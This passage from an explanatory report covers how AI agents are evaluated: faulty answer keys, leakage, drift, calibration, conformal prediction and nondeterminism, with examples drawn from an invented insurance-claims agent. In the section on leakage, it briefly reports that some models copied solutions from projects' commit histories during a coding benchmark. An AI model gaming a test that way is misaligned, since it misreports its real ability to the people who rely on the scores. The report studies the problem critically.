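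One way to check a measure is to test whether it predicts a related outcome that the developers did not train it on. Coston and colleagues cite a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores the risk that a child will be removed from home. Children with higher scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury later. The insurer could check how often customers win appeals against denials that its test marked as correct, though only some customers appeal.

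### Errors in the answer key

Tau-bench tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations, where they look up bookings, issue refunds and change a database. Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of its 50 airline tasks contained errors, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. In their study of agent reliability, Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 clean ones. Accuracy was higher on the clean tasks, and the agents' stated confidence matched their results better, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the reference answer is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, probably in part because a correct answer is marked wrong every time if the reference answer is wrong.

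*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) gives an idea of how much faulty tasks affect scores. An agent built on GPT-4o succeeded in 42% of attempts on the full set of airline tasks. Excluding tasks with wrong reference answers raised this to 55%, and also excluding those with faulty user instructions raised it to 60%. A variant that reviewed its own work scored slightly higher than this agent on the full set but slightly lower once the tasks with wrong answers were excluded. These gaps are small for so few tasks, and the fractions imply that the two agents' subsets differed slightly, but the reversal shows how wrong reference answers could change which system a buyer chooses.

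*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar error in tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. A simulated customer cancels two reservations and asks for the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent answers $708. But the scoring program searches the reply for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights, so it fails the agent even though the agent took all five expected actions and left the database in the correct state.

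Answer keys can also be too lenient. On 24 airline tasks in tau2-bench (a separate defect from the 24 errors in tau-bench), the reference solution changes nothing in the database, and the scorer does not check which tools the agent called. *Veritas* (2026) points out that the scorer therefore cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing. Repairs to Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line, raised some scores and lowered others. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% on one task. On another it fell from 53% to 37%, because a broken setup had led the scorer to accept outputs that the repaired version rejects.

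OpenAI audited two of the best-known coding benchmarks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from open-source software projects. To solve a problem, a model must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details missing from the description, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features not requested in the description.

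The auditors chose problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed, and a model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for better programming to raise the score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks more closely and judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Software engineers, five to each task, identified 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the true number may be higher.

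Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If all 249 broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored more than 66%, so models must have passed many of them. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. On other broken tasks, the models may have guessed the missing requirement or already known the answer.

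Evaluators who look for errors in an answer key tend to start with the failed runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a rubric that language models use to decide whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, after reading a failed run, the policy and the answer key. The model skips any run that passed, so it can find only the errors that lower a score.

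Checking only failures could make the insurer's estimate less accurate. Suppose the insurer reviews the 15 claims marked as errors and finds that the answer key was wrong in five of them. The failure rate drops from 3% to 2%. It then reviews a random 97 of the 485 claims marked as correct and finds that the agent was wrong on two. At that rate, all 485 would contain about ten more errors, which raises the estimated failure rate to 4%.

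### When the answers leak

Leakage occurs when a model has access, in training or testing, to information that will not be available in real use. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gathered reports of it from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Some researchers had used the test data when preparing the training data. Others had given the model an input that reveals the answer, such as a patient's use of blood-pressure drugs in a model meant to predict high blood pressure. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods, and found that the advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors. Their survey covers only known cases, so it does not show what share of all papers has the problem.

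It mostly concerned conventional predictive models. Language models are exposed to leakage in another way, because developers train them on large parts of the public web, where people post benchmarks and their solutions. OpenAI noticed this when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and the software version that introduced it.

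OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced a reference fix or details of a problem description for some tasks, and the Google model did so when given only a problem's identifier. GPT-5 could see the reference fix and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to screen for them. The exercise is good evidence that the models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI also reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, but does not estimate how much this raised their scores.

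An agent can also find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. OpenAI found less memorisation on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference fix.

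Evaluators can reduce leakage by writing new problems and keeping them private, but this makes the answer key harder for outsiders to check. The insurer already has private data, but its old claim files may contain the answer. If a file includes the adjuster's letter to the customer, the agent can copy the decision from it. The insurer would have to remove everything added to the file after the stage at which the agent will decide.

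### Patients unlike those in the test

Epic Systems supplies many US hospitals with patient-record software and a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many hospitals adopted the model before independent researchers had published much evidence about it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), by Wong, Otles and colleagues, reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019.

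Patients developed sepsis in about 7% of the stays. The researchers measured how often the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan result was 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

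The value of an alert also depends on how common the condition is. In Michigan the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it. If it flagged the same percentages in a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis, about 4% of its alerts would be correct. A hospital can therefore get a smaller share of correct alerts than the one that ran the test, even if the model works equally well in both.

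Differences between the patients may not explain the whole gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The two also defined sepsis differently, which is a problem of construct validity. Epic also objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

Later research supports the concern about local differences. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023), Lyons and colleagues compared nine hospitals in one network and found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where patients had more coexisting illnesses. The news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

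Kamran and colleagues re-evaluated the original model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). When they included scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to about chance when they used only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill may therefore have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. This is a form of leakage, and it matters because an early warning is useful only before doctors recognize the sepsis themselves.

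A hospital or an insurer can look for such problems with a silent trial, in which the system handles real cases but nobody acts on its output. The insurer could run its agent on a few hundred current claims that adjusters are also deciding, then compare the two sets of decisions by region and type of claim. The comparison would cover the insurer's actual customers, but only for the months of the trial.

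### Change after the test

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, that makes earlier evidence less applicable. It affected Epic's sepsis model abruptly in spring 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) that daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%. The model had not changed, but many more of the patients were seriously ill with a disease that did not exist when Epic developed the model.

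For the invented insurer, a storm that brings mostly flood claims would change the inputs. Software can detect such a change without knowing any correct answers, by converting each claim into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing recent claims with those in the test. The change may not cause errors, because the agent might handle flood claims perfectly well. The correct decision could also change for claims that look the same as before, for example if a court ruled that policies must cover burst drains. An input monitor would miss this, so the insurer also needs adjusters to keep checking a sample of decisions.

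Suppose the adjusters check 100 random claims a week. At the original error rate of 3%, they will find three errors a week on average, but in some weeks they will find more by chance. The insurer must choose how many errors should trigger an investigation. The table shows the results of three choices, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Errors that trigger an alarm | False alarms if the rate is still 3% | Average wait for an alarm if the rate doubles to 6% |
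|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | one every 12 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 8 or more | one every 2 years | 4 weeks |
| 9 or more | one every 6 years | 7 weeks |

At 10,000 claims a month, a doubled error rate means about 70 extra wrong decisions a week. Waiting seven weeks for an alarm instead of two leads to about 350 more wrong decisions. A low threshold avoids most of these but sends staff to investigate false alarms several times a year, and they may stop taking the alarms seriously. Pan and colleagues advise choosing a detection method based on the consequences of false alarms and delay. Checking more claims each week would reduce both, but would take more of the adjusters' time.

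A sequential test gets more from the same sample by combining evidence from several weeks. A common version, the cumulative sum, subtracts a reference value between the normal and the worrying level from each week's count and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero whenever it would become negative. With a reference value of 4.5, weekly counts of 6, 7, 6 and 7 give running totals of 1.5, 4, 5.5 and 8. None of these weeks reaches nine errors, but together they are a clear warning. The insurer still has to choose the total that triggers an alarm, so the trade-off remains. Pan and colleagues warn that successive observations are often related, whereas simple tests assume they are independent. One storm can produce a run of similar errors and a false alarm, just as related claims made the insurer's original test less informative.

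A new prompt, a new model or a document added to the collection that the agent searches may also change the system, and the original test results may then no longer apply. In conventional software, an engineer can often work out which functions an edit affects and retest those. A language model processes its whole prompt together, so a new instruction about receipts could alter decisions on claims that involve no receipt. The operator can check for such effects by rerunning a fixed set of cases with known answers after every change. These reruns will not detect changes in the world unless someone keeps the answers up to date.

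An update can cause trouble even if the overall failure rate stays the same. Suppose the new version of the agent also gets 15 of the 500 invented test claims wrong, but a completely different 15. The failure rate is still 3%, yet the agent has changed its decision on 30 claims. Adjusters who had learned to double-check accidents abroad may now be checking the wrong claims. Ferrario and Hatherley call such unexplained changes "update opacity" and are particularly concerned with people whose trust in a system rests on experience with an earlier version.

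They describe several ways a change can go unexplained. The operator may not have kept a version record of what changed, or may have recorded it in technical documents that users never see or, like a doctor in an emergency, have no time to read. A regulator's approval does not solve the problem, because the EU's AI Act permits many updates without a new assessment, and some of these change how people should interpret the output.

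Ferrario and Hatherley propose that operators set thresholds in advance and inform users when a change exceeds them. They reject announcing every update because it would overload users, and halting updates because the system would drift. The insurer might decide to tell its adjusters whenever the error rate for any type of claim moves by more than two percentage points. It could apply this rule to car claims, which arrive in large numbers, but for a type with only a dozen claims a month, the insurer would need many months to tell such a change from chance.

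## Whether stated confidence matches the rate of error

An agent's stated confidence can help identify the claims it is likely to get wrong, which a failure rate of 3% does not do. Suppose the agent in the invented example states its confidence in each decision, and 13 of its 15 test errors are among the 100 claims with the lowest confidence. The insurer could send those 100 claims to adjusters and let the agent decide the other 400, where it makes two errors. If the adjusters decide correctly, the error rate across all 500 claims falls from 3% to 0.4%, although the agent itself is no more accurate.

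### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. When a well-calibrated agent states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Evaluators usually sort decisions into bins of similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − c|, summed over the bins.

Here n is the number of decisions in a bin, N is the total number, a is the share of the bin's decisions that were right, and c is their average confidence. Zero is the best possible result.

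Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to separate correct from incorrect outputs. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It compares every correct decision with every incorrect one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct decision has the higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs.

Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's sepsis model scored 0.63 on this measure in Michigan.

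The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)², summed over the decisions.

The Brier score for a single decision is (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score for stating c is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which is lowest when c = q. An agent therefore can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

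The table compares three invented versions of the claims agent. They make the same decisions, including 15 errors, but state different levels of confidence.

| Version | Confidence on 400 easier claims (2 errors) | Confidence on 100 harder claims (13 errors) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 97% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.029 |
| B | 99.5% | 87% | 0 | 0.84 | 0.027 |
| C | 80% | 60% | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.072 |

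Version A is perfectly calibrated, because it always states 97% and is right 97% of the time. But its confidence doesn't help adjusters decide which claims to check. If they review 100 claims, they have to pick them at random, and will find three errors on average. With version B or C, they can pick the 100 harder claims and find 13.

Version C is far too cautious and has the worst Brier score, so a buyer who looked only at that score would choose version A instead and lose the ability to find most errors. Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models. Reliability, Competence, and Confidence in Decision-Making*, prove a general form of this point. When a decision depends on whether a score is above a cut-off, a model that ranks cases correctly can achieve the best possible result even if it is poorly calibrated. Their proof assumes that the user applies the best cut-off, and finding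 it requires cases with known answers. The insurer also needs calibrated figures to weigh the chance of an error against its cost, for instance when deciding whether a £50,000 claim at 90% confidence needs a second look.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose an agent states 99% confidence in each of 100 claims and gets 91 right, then states 91% confidence in each of another 100 and gets 99 right. If one bin covers everything from 90% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 95% and the ECE is 0. If the two sets fall in separate bins, the ECE is 0.08.

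### Where confidence comes from

One source of confidence is the probability that a language model gave to the tokens in its answer. This measures how likely the model was to produce those words, not how likely the answer is to be right. A correct answer may have many possible wordings, each with a small share of the probability. An agent that has just written a page of argument for denying a claim will probably give the word "deny" a high probability, even if the argument is bad. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) notes that commercial providers often withhold token probabilities and that training on human feedback can distort them.

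Users can ask the model how confident it is, but it generates the reply the same way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models have learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right.

A model's unprompted hedges are a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. The models also answered 471 questions that did not make clear whom or what they were about, and they first stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context in only 27 cases.

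Another method is to run the model several times and measure how often its answers agree. This requires no access to the model's internal probabilities, but every extra run costs money, and it misses errors that the model makes every time. For example, the invented agent that misread 04/03 as 3 April on all twenty runs would appear completely certain.

Evaluators can correct confidence scores using cases with known answers. The simplest correction replaces each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that level, which would turn version C in the table into version B. Temperature scaling instead divides the model's raw scores by a single constant before converting them to probabilities. The evaluator chooses the constant that best fits the known cases. A constant above 1 makes an overconfident model's probabilities less extreme.

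These corrections improve calibration, but they cannot add discrimination if the original confidence scores have none. Version A gives every claim the same 97% confidence, and changing that number would not separate its errors from its correct decisions. The corrections also assume that new cases resemble the known ones.

### How recent models perform

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after finishing each task. Among the 15 models they tested, recent ones were noticeably better calibrated, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, or how well the ratings separate successful tasks from failed ones, generally improved on tau-bench, a customer-service test. On GAIA, which sets general assistant tasks involving web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, calibration improved but discrimination generally did not, and in some of the newest models it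 got worse.

Rabanser and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability. This measure rises with accuracy, although they describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence would score 0.79, while version A of the invented claims agent would score 0.97, even though neither agent's confidence helps anyone find its errors.

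For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of Google's most recent models in the test. Its stated confidence was nearly always either near 25% or above 80%.

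ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence for a gap between accuracy and calibration, because its Brier score matched that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places and the Brier score itself rewards accuracy. A clearer sign is that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

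Models can be much more overconfident on harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. They excluded 13 that already had solutions or had faulty wording. The model's average confidence on the remaining 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

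The model's confidence was still somewhat useful for choosing problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems (24%) it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70 (7%). The AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.9. Some of the solved problems also shared a method, so the true uncertainty is greater. The way the list was made probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that picks problems it rates highly will tend to pick ones it has overrated.

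### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to put a range around each new output, with a guarantee about how often such ranges contain the right answer. The split version calculates the range from cases that were not used to train the model. Suppose the invented agent also estimates how much to pay on each claim, and the insurer wants a range that misses the correct payment at most 5% of the time.

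1. The insurer collects 500 calibration claims for which it knows the correct payment.
2. It gives each claim a score, the absolute difference between the agent's estimate and the correct payment.
3. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and calculates (500 + 1) × 0.95 = 475.95, which it rounds up to 476. The 476th smallest score is the threshold. Suppose it is £240.
4. For each new claim, it adds the threshold to the estimate and subtracts it. An estimate of £1,800 gives a range from £1,560 to £2,040.

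The guarantee holds even if the agent's estimates are poor, though the ranges will then be wide. But it requires the 500 old claims and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 501 claims is equally likely. Random draws from the same source meet this condition. If the claims are exchangeable, the new claim's score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the 476 smallest is 476/501, just over 95%.

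This guarantee is an average over all claims and may not hold for a particular type. If 90% of claims concern cars and 10% concern floods, the ranges can contain the correct payment for 95% of all claims while doing so for 98% of car claims and only 68% of flood claims. The insurer can calculate a separate threshold for each type, but with a 5% error target it needs at least 19 calibration claims of each. The guarantee is also an average over the possible sets of calibration claims. With a particular set of 500, the true rate will usually be between 93% and 97%.

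Drift breaks the guarantee because new claims no longer come from the same source as the old ones. After a storm, the insurer's ranges could miss far more than 5% of correct payments, and the calculation would not show it. Dependence between successive claims also breaks exchangeability, as Pan and colleagues note.

The same steps work for approvals and denials. The score is 1 minus the confidence the agent gave the correct decision, and the output is the set of decisions whose scores are at or below the threshold. If the set for a new claim contains both decisions, the claim goes to an adjuster. A 5% target would be pointless for the invented agent, because its first choice is already right 97% of the time. With a 1% target, the threshold is the 496th smallest score, so it depends on a few of the agent's worst cases.

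Even then, the error rate on the claims that the agent decides alone can exceed 1%. A set that contains both decisions always includes the right one, so all the errors fall on the other claims. If the set contains both decisions for a fifth of the claims, the error rate on the rest could be 1.25%.

### Referring doubtful cases to people

An operator can also choose a confidence level below which the agent must refer a case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself. Version B of the invented agent has an error rate of 3% at full coverage and 0.5% at 80% coverage. At 10,000 claims a month, referring 2,000 claims would prevent about 260 wrong decisions if the adjusters made no mistakes. With version A, the same number of reviews would prevent about 60. Whether the reviews are worthwhile in either case depends partly on their cost.

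The 0.5% error rate comes from two errors in 400 claims, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.1% to 1.8%. The rate is probably also too low if the insurer chose the cut-off by looking at the same claims. The insurer should choose the cut-off on one set of claims and measure the error rate on another.

Telling the agent to refer any claim on which it is less than 95% sure may not work as intended. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemma 27B model could decline to answer questions. Without a stated threshold, the model tended to decline only when its confidence was below about 39%. When the researchers gave it a threshold, it gave too little weight to its own confidence, so a one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold. The insurer would have more control if a conventional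 program compared each confidence score with the threshold.

### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models may answer too readily because developers compare them on tests that reward guessing. The paper explains separately why hallucinations (plausible but false statements) arise and why they persist.

Language models make some factual errors because initial training teaches them to imitate text, and some facts follow no pattern that they could learn. They would make some errors even if the training text contained none. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

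"Why Language Models Hallucinate", by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations persist because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine marked answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".

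One proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a guess has probability p of being correct, the guess earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 3 points for a target of 75% and 9 points for a target of 90%.

The peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment with four models and 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered both normally and with a safeguard, in which it produced two answers, compared them and declined to respond if they disagreed. With the safeguard, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counted only right answers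 would therefore rank GPT-5 lower with the safeguard than without it. The other three models showed the same pattern.

When the questions stated a penalty for errors and the scoring applied it, the safeguard raised every model's score. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Scores were also higher with the safeguard when the questions stated that there was no penalty, but then the models picked the better of their two answers instead of declining.

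This experiment shows which systems a scoring rule favours, but not how much existing tests have contributed to hallucination, because the researchers did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. Human preferences are another possible cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about tests but adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers who train models on those preferences also reward confidence, and changing the benchmarks would not remove that incentive.

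Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. Training a model to follow any target a user chooses may also be hard. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) tries to do this but describes an earlier attempt that failed when researchers varied the target across its full range during training. It also cites an argument that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every penalty well.

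*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite results from the AbstentionBench benchmark showing that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions.

The insurer can apply an error penalty in its own tests without waiting for public benchmarks to change. If it judges that a wrong decision costs 19 times as much as a correct automatic decision saves, it can compare agents by giving one point for each correct decision, deducting 19 for each wrong one, and giving none for a referral. This penalty corresponds to a target of 19/20, or 95%.

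## Why the same input can give different outputs

Suppose the insurer in the invented example submits the same claim to its agent twice, and the agent approves it the first time and denies it the second. Disagreement between runs can be a sign that a claim is doubtful, but some of its causes are unrelated to the claim. Nondeterminism is variation in output when the input and settings are unchanged. Following a single request helps show where it comes from.

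### The path of one request

The agent's software first assembles the model's input from the insurer's instructions, the claim form, the policy wording it retrieves and a list of tools. It sends this input to a server, which usually groups it with other users' requests into a batch because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, work more efficiently on many requests at once. For each token of the output, the model scores the candidates and the server picks one. When the text is complete, the agent's software interprets it as an action, such as a query to the policy database, and adds the result to the next input.

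Variation can enter at every stage. The table is adapted from a classification by Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*.

| Stage | What can differ between runs | What would keep it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the input | Retrieved documents, memory, available tools | Saving the complete input and reusing it |
| Selecting the model | The version behind a model's name | Fixing the version, if the provider allows it |
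| Computing the scores | Batch, type of GPU, number format, software libraries | A fixed order of addition on the same hardware and software |
| Picking a token | The random draw | Temperature zero, or a fixed seed |
| Reading the output as an action | Validation rules, retries, timeouts | The same software and timing |
| Getting results from tools | Live databases, web pages, people's replies | Recorded or simulated results |

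Developers add the random draw because it makes text more varied. In an agent, it can also change which action the agent takes. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-service agent whose next token starts one of four actions. Looking up the order has a probability of 63.7%, escalating the case 20.2%, asking a question 14.2% and denying the request 1.9%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of a denial to 7.9%, and lowering it to 0.5 cuts the chance to 0.1%.

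Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the other causes in the table remain. If the policy database changes between two runs, the agent is working from different information. Providers may also replace a model without changing its name, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS*. Variation in the scores themselves is harder to see because it can occur even when the model, input and settings are the same.

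### Rounding and batches

In ordinary arithmetic, the order of addition doesn't affect the total. On a computer it can:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Computers usually store numbers like 0.1 and 1e20 (a 1 followed by 20 zeros) in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. Their sum has more digits than the format can hold, so the 0.1 is lost in rounding. The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The lab also summed eight numbers that add up to exactly zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

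A language model computes each score from very long sums, and adding the terms in a different order changes the score slightly. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the GPU programs that generate text, called kernels, add in a fixed order for a given batch, although many engineers have assumed that the order varies because the GPU's cores finish their work at unpredictable times. When the lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, every result was identical.

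The order of the additions depends on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can compute a complete sum for one request. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results, which changes the rounding. A customer's claim can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other requests reach the server at the same time. Most servers lack batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it.

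Experiments support this explanation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's preferred next token at 32,640 points in various texts. The preferred token never changed when they ran each text twice on its own, but it changed at 62 points (0.19%) when they ran the text in a batch of 32. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, still attribute the changing order to whatever else is running on the GPU, but their test prompts shared batches with other prompts, so their results fit either explanation.

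Batching affects outputs erratically. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt that produced the same text when run alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but a different text in a batch of 8. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching altered about 54% of the gaps between the top two scores for 384-token texts in batches of 8 or 16, but none for 512-token texts at any batch size they tried. An insurer that tested claims of only one length might wrongly conclude that its server was deterministic.

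### From a rounding error to a different text

Most changes in the scores have no visible effect, because the leading token stays ahead. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the condition for a change. If z₁ and z₂ are the two highest scores, and rounding changes them by e₁ and e₂, the runner-up overtakes the leader when

e₂ − e₁ > z₁ − z₂.

Suppose the invented agent gives "approve" a score of 5.020 and "deny" 5.000. In another batch, rounding lowers the score for "approve" by 0.015 and raises the score for "deny" by 0.010. The scores are now 5.005 and 5.010, and the agent denies the claim. If the scores had been 2 points apart, the same rounding would not have changed the decision. All 62 changes that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found occurred where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of the points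 they tested.

One changed token can alter everything after it, because the model computes each new token from the text so far. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, generating 512 tokens for each. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further matching text.

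Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 outputs were identical. The experiment used only one prompt and one model, so it doesn't establish how much outputs typically vary.

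Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same output either. A seed sets the starting point of a pseudo-random number generator, so it produces the same sequence each time. To pick a token, the server divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals as wide as the tokens' probabilities and checks where the next random number falls. Suppose "approve" covers the interval from 0 to 0.600 and the random number is 0.5995. If rounding lowers the upper end to 0.599, the same random number selects a different token. Fu and colleagues found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 vary most, while those close to 0 or 1 barely change. At temperature zero, the seed has no effect because no random number is drawn.

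### Number formats and accuracy

Hardware and number formats cause larger differences than batching does. Two common formats, BF16 and FP16, both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 keeps fewer digits, so its rounding steps are eight times as coarse. The same model may run in BF16 on one server and in FP16 on another. Du and colleagues compared the two formats at temperature zero on the same type of GPU, using six models and three benchmarks. Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different texts in the two formats. In their main tests, repeated runs in the same format gave identical texts, so an operator who repeated runs on a single server would not have noticed the problem.

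Outputs that differ in wording often reach the same result. On a set of programming problems, one small Qwen model gave identical text in the BF16 and FP16 formats only 26.2% of the time, but its two programs had the same test outcome 97.6% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems, the same model scored 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, but 9 problems were right only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so the format decided whether the answer was correct on 19 problems. A Llama model that answered 66% correctly changed between right and wrong on only 2%.

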